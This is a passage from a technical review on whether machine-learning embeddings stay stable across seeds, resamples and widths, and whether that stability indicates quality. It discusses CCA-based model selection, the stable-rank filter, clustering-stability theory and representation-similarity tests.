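ICA's individual components can still change between runs. Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, ran ICA ten times on the same 300-dimensional vectors for 50,000 words and grouped similar components from different runs into 300 clusters. Only 118 clusters were consistent for English, 104 for Chinese and 64 for Japanese, where consistent means a quality index (from 0 to 1) above 0.8. CCA would have given every pair of runs a perfect score, because ICA with 300 components is an invertible linear map of the 300 original coordinates.

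Newer applied studies also tend to vary only the seed. *Providing context* compares two kinds of variational autoencoder for brain activity across four seeds. It uses linear regression to predict one run's embedding from another's and reports the average R². In most cases with small embeddings, one kind was significantly more reliable than the other.

*Control-Anchored QUBO Clustering Reveals Control-Distant Postural Control Patterns* (2026) shows how the random seed affected both an autoencoder and the results derived from it. The study trained the autoencoder on recordings of people's balance after COVID-19, using a codebook of 128 learned patterns. Three seeds gave reconstruction errors between 0.0008 and 0.0012, but the models used 28, 49 and 34 of the patterns. The study then identified samples that differed from those of healthy controls. Depending on the seed, this group included between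 90 and 172 of the 1,366 post-COVID samples, nearly a twofold difference, but it never included any of the 307 control samples.

Other studies keep the embedding fixed and resample only the analysis that follows. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) refitted linear predictors of chemical properties on 100 bootstrap copies of the training data. For nearly all properties, the median cosine similarity between the refitted predictors' directions and the original direction was close to 1. The directions are therefore stable within one embedding of the molecules, but retraining the embedding could still change where the molecules lie.

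### Wider embeddings

Increasing the width of an embedding can make it more or less stable. In *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, Schumacher, Reichelt and Strohmaier (2026) trained more than 150,000 graph embeddings with five methods, at widths from 4 to 4,096. For each of seven real graphs, they trained 30 embeddings per method and width, changing only the random choices in training.

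Node2vec and ASNE generally became more stable as the embedding width increased. The stability of GraphSAGE and VERSE often decreased, or rose and fell. The most stable width was not always the one that gave the best predictions. Schumacher and colleagues tuned the training settings at a width of 128 and reused them at all other widths, so some of the instability at extreme widths may come from unsuitable settings. To check this, they retuned the settings for each width on one dataset.

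In earlier work on word embeddings, the stability of nearest neighbours often stopped improving once the width reached about 300, according to the review by Schumacher and colleagues. The image classifiers that Morcos and colleagues compared also became more alike as their width increased.

Sparse autoencoders describe each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. As the dictionary grows, the average stability of its directions can fall even though the number of stable directions rises. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) retrained such dictionaries with new seeds and found matches for 91.8% of the directions in a dictionary of 512, 87.0% in one of 4,096 and 54.5% in one of 32,768. The number of matched directions rose from 470 in the smallest dictionary to 17,856 in the largest. The largest dictionary also used 64 directions at a time instead of 32,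 so its size may not be the only reason for the lower percentage. Mean canonical correlation can fall in the same way when a wider embedding keeps all its stable directions and adds unstable ones.

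## Whether a stable embedding is a good one

The fourth premise is that agreement between runs means the models have learned real structure in the data. This premise matters most when a researcher has no labels to check an embedding against, because poor training settings can make an embedding much worse. When Jeong and Donnat trained one graph-embedding method on Cora with different settings, the accuracy of a linear classifier on the embeddings ranged from 30% to 73%. The training loss is a poor guide to the better settings because some settings change its scale and a model can reach a low loss with a trivial solution.

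### Why real structure should reappear

A model learns patterns that hold across the population, but also some that appear in its sample by chance. Two archives from the same newspaper will both contain sport and politics, so a model trained on either can learn to separate the two topics. If one archive links football with rain because of a few wet matches, the other probably won't. Runs that mostly learned chance patterns should therefore agree less, as Morcos and colleagues found for networks trained on shuffled labels.

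If two runs on separate samples agree closely, and the agreement is well above chance, most of what they learned cannot be an accident of sampling. But the patterns they share may not be useful.

### Stable for the wrong reasons

An algorithm that ignores its data is perfectly stable. Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006), give the example of a clustering algorithm that puts everything into one cluster. The equivalent embedding, with constant coordinates, has no variance, so its canonical correlations are undefined. But an embedding that consists of an article's word count and its number of capital letters would have canonical correlations of 1 across all resamples, whatever the archive contained.

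Trained models can also consistently learn a nuisance variable, such as the brightness of an image. Suppose models trained on tissue images with one choice of settings learn brightness, contrast and blur, each with a correlation of 0.98 between runs. With another choice, they learn brightness with a correlation of 0.98 and two features of the cells with correlations of 0.75. The mean correlations are 0.98 and 0.83, so a researcher who picks the more stable settings gets an embedding with no information about the cells. When the nuisance variable can be measured, as brightness can, the researcher can check how well it predicts the canonical variables.

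A bias in the original data is harder to detect because it carries over into every resample. If the archive covers one district mainly through crime reports, every run may place that district's name close to words about crime. More runs won't reveal the problem, and a larger archive collected in the same way would make the association more stable.

One of the six tests in *ReSi* uses a deliberate bias of this kind. It adds an artificial feature to the training data that reveals the correct label, and varies how reliably it does so from one group of five models to the next. A similarity measure does well if it gives higher scores to models from the same group than to models from different groups. So when all five models in a group rely on the shortcut, a good measure should give them high similarity scores.

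Useful features can be unstable too, if they are rare. Suppose five of the 10,000 articles in the news archive are early reports of a disease outbreak, and a model must be trained on at least five such articles, counting repeats, to learn the topic. A bootstrap copy has about a 56% chance of containing enough of them, so in about 49% of pairs of runs, one run learns the topic and the other doesn't. Even complete disagreement about this direction would lower the mean of 100 correlations by at most 0.01, and a comparison set of 2,000 articles would contain only about one article on the outbreak. The effect on the mean is small, but it favours settings that never learn the topic.

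### Dimensional collapse and the stable-rank filter

Jeong and Donnat describe dimensional collapse, in which an embedding uses only a few of its available dimensions, as common in self-supervised learning, where models train without labels. Whether collapse raises a CCA score depends on what the low-variance directions contain. Suppose two runs have learned (s, 0.01·e) and (s, 0.01·f), where s is a shared signal and e and f are unrelated noise, all with variance one. Whitening scales the noise up to the same variance as the signal, so the canonical correlations are 1 and 0 and their mean is 0.5. If the software discards the low-variance direction, the score is 1. The score is also 1 if e and f are the same, which could happen when both models embed the same graph and smooth their vectors over the same edges.

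To guard against collapse, Jeong and Donnat discard settings whose embeddings have a low stable rank:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_p²) / σ₁²

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value of the embedding matrix. For a centred embedding, the stable rank is the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction. It equals p if all directions have the same variance and approaches 1 if one direction has almost all the variance. The collapsed runs above have a stable rank of 1.0001.

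Jeong and Donnat require a stable rank of at least 2. They also mention an alternative, RankMe, which divides each singular value by their sum and takes the exponential of the entropy of the resulting shares. The table shows both measures for embeddings of width eight.

| Variances along the eight directions | Stable rank | Passes the threshold of 2 | RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight of 1 | 8 | yes | 8 |
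| One of 10, seven of 1 | 1.7 | no | 7.1 |
| Two of 1, six of 0.0001 | 2.0006 | yes | 2.4 |
| One of 1, seven of 0.0001 | 1.0007 | no | 1.4 |

The embedding in the second row fails even though seven of its directions have substantial variance. Dividing its strongest column by √10 would turn it into the embedding in the first row without changing any canonical correlation. So the filter depends on scale, although the CCA score does not. An embedding of width two can pass only if both directions have exactly the same variance.

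The filter can also depend on where the origin is, because the formula uses the embedding's raw values. Two uncorrelated columns with variance 1 have a stable rank of 2 when centred, but only 1.02 if both have a mean of 5. A researcher who uses the filter should centre the embedding first.

Jeong and Donnat suggest setting the threshold at a reasonable lower bound for the number of dimensions the data require. They acknowledge that a higher threshold may exclude good models, while a lower one lets more collapsed models through. No threshold can detect an embedding that uses several dimensions for nuisances.

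### Choosing settings by agreement

For each combination of settings, Jeong and Donnat average the CCA distance over 20 pairs of models trained on bootstrap copies of the graph. They discard settings with a stable rank below 2, then choose the settings with the smallest average distance.

They first tested the distance on artificial data with known clusters, using 15 graphs generated from the same process instead of bootstrap copies. The rank correlation between distance and prediction accuracy was −0.71, so settings with better agreement usually gave better predictions. This is a favourable case, because the clusters were both the main structure in the data and the prediction target, and there was no strong nuisance variation that could have produced agreement instead.

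The next test used tissue from mouse spleens, breast cancers and colorectal cancers. Each dataset contains several graphs, so it did not need the bootstrap either. Jeong and Donnat trained CCA-SSG, a method that makes the embeddings of two altered copies of a graph similar while penalising correlated coordinates. They varied only the penalty's weight, λ, over eight values from 0.000001 to 10. For the spleen, they measured accuracy against expert labels. For the cancers, they predicted which of two immune patterns a tumour had and reported the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random tumour with one pattern above a random tumour with the other.

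The last column of the table is calculated from their published averages.

| Tissue | λ with the smallest distance | Score at that λ | Best score at any λ | Rank correlation of distance and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse spleen | 0.001 | 0.413 | 0.415 | −0.38 |
| Breast cancer | 0.1 | 0.876 | 0.876 | −0.45 |
| Colorectal cancer | 1 | 0.935 | 0.941 | −0.83 |

The setting with the smallest average distance was the best one in one dataset and close to the best in two others. With only eight settings, a rank correlation has to be stronger than about −0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the colorectal correlation is. In the spleen data, the four smallest values of λ gave almost the same accuracy, between 0.411 and 0.415, but their average distances ranged from 21,741 to 58,398. In the breast cancer data, the two smallest average distances were 3,149 and 3,425, with standard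 deviations of 1,111 and 1,566, so the choice between those settings may have been partly luck.

As explained earlier, these distances are almost certainly squared. Squaring can change which setting has the smallest average. Suppose one setting gives two pairs with distances of 10 and 30, and another gives two pairs with distances of 21 each. The first has the smaller average distance, 20 compared with 21, but the second has the smaller average squared distance, 441 compared with 500. The squared version is easier to interpret because, within one dataset, it ranks settings by their mean correlation.

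### What CCA adds on the benchmark graphs

Jeong and Donnat tested the full procedure on ten standard graphs, six with classification tasks and four with regression tasks. They searched over four learning methods and their settings, with the embedding width fixed at eight, and looked at the task scores only after choosing a method and settings. The average classification score was 0.68, compared with 0.41 for BGRL, one of the four methods, at its default settings. This is the 65.9% improvement reported in the paper's abstract.

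Choosing the settings with the highest stable rank, without CCA, also gave an average of 0.68. On regression, the CCA procedure averaged 0.34 and stable rank 0.24, but most of that gap comes from the Twitch network, where the scores were 0.52 and 0.15. On the other three regression graphs, the averages were 0.28 and 0.27. A third criterion, SelfCluster, measures how tightly an embedding's items cluster compared with random points. It also averaged 0.34 on regression, but only 0.63 on classification.

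Part of the improvement over the default came from being able to switch learning methods. Jeong and Donnat also report results for three of the methods separately. The table shows average classification scores.

| Methods searched | Default settings | CCA with the filter | Highest stable rank | SelfCluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| BGRL only | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
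| CCA-SSG only | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| GRACE only | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

The rows cover slightly different sets of graphs, and the default score for GRACE comes from only three graphs. Among the eight criteria that Jeong and Donnat compared, CCA with the filter had the lowest average for BGRL and the highest for GRACE.

On all six classification graphs, choosing among the settings of all four methods gave the same score as choosing among those of CCA-SSG alone, so the procedure probably picked CCA-SSG every time. On three of the six graphs, the GRACE setting chosen by the same criterion scored higher, for example 0.83 instead of 0.73 on a network of Amazon photo products. CCA-SSG trains its embeddings to agree across altered copies of a graph, so a criterion based on agreement may favour it even when another method is better for the task.

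The rank correlations between each criterion and the task score over all settings are better evidence for CCA. The correlation for CCA distance was negative, as intended, on nine of the ten graphs, including −0.77 on PubMed and −0.66 on Cora. The exception was a network of computer scientists who had written papers together, where it was 0.19. The correlation averaged −0.34 for classification and −0.30 for regression. For regression, the average correlation for each of the seven other criteria, including stable rank, had the wrong sign.

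CCA seems to rank settings more consistently than the alternatives, but the correlations are modest and the settings it picks are not clearly better. Jeong and Donnat applied the filter in both comparisons, so neither isolates CCA's contribution. Choosing at random among the settings that pass the filter would show how much of the improvement comes from the filter alone. The CCA procedure also takes much more computation, since it needs 40 trained models per setting and stable rank needs only one.

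### The older debate about clustering

Statisticians had already debated whether stability indicates quality when choosing the number of clusters, k. If k is too large, the algorithm has to split a real cluster, and if k is too small, it has to merge real clusters. Which clusters it splits or merges should depend on the sample, so the most stable k should be the right one.

Ben-David and colleagues proved that this reasoning fails for large samples. They studied algorithms that minimise an objective, such as k-means, which chooses k centres to minimise the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. If the objective has a single best solution for the population, the algorithm is stable. With enough data, the clusterings from two samples are both close to that solution, and so to each other. The solution need not be meaningful. For example, points spread evenly between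 0 and 1 have no clusters, but k-means is stable on them for every k.

The algorithm is unstable if a symmetry in the data turns one best solution into a different one. Suppose the points are spread evenly within each of two intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16, and the researcher asks for three clusters. The algorithm has to split one of the intervals. If the intervals hold equal shares of the points, both splits are equally good, so different samples will lead to different splits. If the left interval holds slightly less than half the points, splitting the right one is slightly better, and k = 3 becomes stable although the data still have two groups.

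Stability then depends mainly on the amount of data. If the left interval holds 49% of the points, two samples of 100 points lead to different splits about half the time. With samples of 10,000 points, the splits differ about 17% of the time, and with samples of 100,000 they almost never differ, but the extra data doesn't make the split any more sensible.

Embeddings may behave similarly. Roeder and colleagues' theorem gives conditions under which models with the same predictions have the same embedding up to a linear map. When those conditions hold, two runs with enough data and successful training should have canonical correlations close to 1, whether or not the embedding is useful. This is only an analogy, because the clustering theorem assumes that the algorithm finds the best solution, and neural network training may not.

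Ben-David and colleagues distinguish this large-sample behaviour from instability caused by a small sample or an algorithm that misses the best solution. Embedding studies probably measure mostly the second kind. A low score can then show that the researcher needs more data or a more reliable training method, even if a high score is weak evidence of quality.

Later work found a partial link between stability and good clusters. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) showed that a clustering is stable if few points lie near the boundaries between its clusters, as one would expect when groups are well separated. But they also gave examples of stable clusterings whose boundaries run through dense regions. They added that no guarantee that holds for every possible population can link the stability measured in a finite sample to the true stability. In the example with two intervals, the amount of data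 needed for the result to settle grows without limit as the shares approach equality.

The 2006 paper concludes that success in choosing the number of clusters by stability should be seen as the exception. It leaves open which features of real data make the method work in practice.

### A case where good solutions agree and bad ones differ

Stability is a better guide to quality when there is a specific reason for good solutions to be alike and bad ones to differ. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) studied such a case in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*. Their variational autoencoders are meant to learn disentangled embeddings, in which each coordinate stands for one factor, such as an object's colour or position. Earlier theory suggested that successful models learn the same coordinates in each run, except for their order and sign. Failed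 models mix the factors, and each run can mix them differently.

Duan and colleagues compared each model with others that had the same settings but different seeds. They measured how well each coordinate in one model matched each coordinate in another, and gave the pair a high score when every informative coordinate had one strong match. A coordinate counted as informative if the model used it to distinguish images. CCA would not work here, because rotating a disentangled embedding mixes its factors without changing any canonical correlation.

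They tested the method on 5,400 models from six families. On two datasets with known factors, its ranking had an average correlation of 0.54 with the rankings from four measures that use the true factors. This rose to 0.60 when they also compared models with different settings. The four measures agreed with one another only slightly better, with an average correlation of 0.67. The method's scores also predicted performance on later tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.80 for the fairness of a classifier and 0.56 for how quickly a reinforcement learning agent learned. The method needed few runs. In one test, increasing the number of comparisons per model from five to 45 raised its correlation with a standard measure only from 0.51 to 0.61.

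This is the strongest result in favour of the fourth premise. It supports agreement between seeds as a sign of quality for one type of model, but it doesn't test agreement between resamples, because all the models in each comparison were trained on the same data.

Duan and colleagues also describe two limitations that apply to other stability scores. One is a herd effect, in which a model's score depends on the models it is compared with, so the method cannot recognise a single good model among many bad ones. The other is that models that learn only some of the factors often score higher than those that learn all of them, the same problem as with the rare topic in the news archive. They therefore report the number of informative coordinates, so that a researcher can choose the best model for a given number of factors. This avoids the fixed threshold of the stable-rank filter.

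### Testing similarity measures against behaviour

Another test of the premise is whether models with similar embeddings also behave alike. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* took the most accurate model in each collection as a reference. For every other model, it measured the distance from the reference's representation and the difference in accuracy, then calculated the rank correlation between these two measures. A high correlation means that models with representations further from the reference's also tend to differ more from it in accuracy. The table shows the results for BERT language models.

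| What differed between the models | Task | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | matching questions with answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and layer | recognising sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | recognising sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
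| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The study in the fourth row gives a reason to take disagreement between embeddings seriously. It compared 100 models that did about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs, but whose accuracy on misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The distances between their embeddings, measured only on ordinary sentences, partly predicted which models would do badly on the misleading pairs.

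In the last two rows, none of the measures was very informative. The same was true of 100 image classifiers tested on corrupted photographs, where the correlations were 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA. The researchers could not compute PWCCA for those networks because the networks had more units than there were images. Two runs can therefore look alike on ordinary data but handle unusual inputs differently.

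PWCCA can also exaggerate differences. When the study compared two BERT models trained from different seeds, the PWCCA distance between their seventh layers was greater than the distance between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. Yet changing the seed had only a weak effect on the accuracy of classifiers trained on these layers, while changing the layer had a strong effect. Low PWCCA similarity between runs is therefore a reason to test the embeddings on a task before rejecting them.

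These tests have an advantage over a stability study because they start from a model known to be good. They use the most accurate model as the reference because inaccurate models may differ even more from one another if they make different mistakes. The fourth premise also relies on inaccurate models tending to differ. But if they make the same mistakes, as they may when they share a shortcut, they will agree with each other without being any better.

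In a newer study of recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex, Bertram and colleagues found large losses of information that similarity scores did not detect. They compared small subsets of neurons with the full recorded set. With the best selection method, 5% of the neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on every measure tested, including RSA, CKA and Procrustes. They then compared subsets spread across all response types with subsets drawn from a few groups of similar neurons. In one cortical area, a nearest-neighbour classifier had an accuracy of 0.80 with the first kind of subset and 0.20 with the second, while the correlation-based scores stayed close to their maximum. The study did not include CCA, so whether it would detect the loss remains untested.
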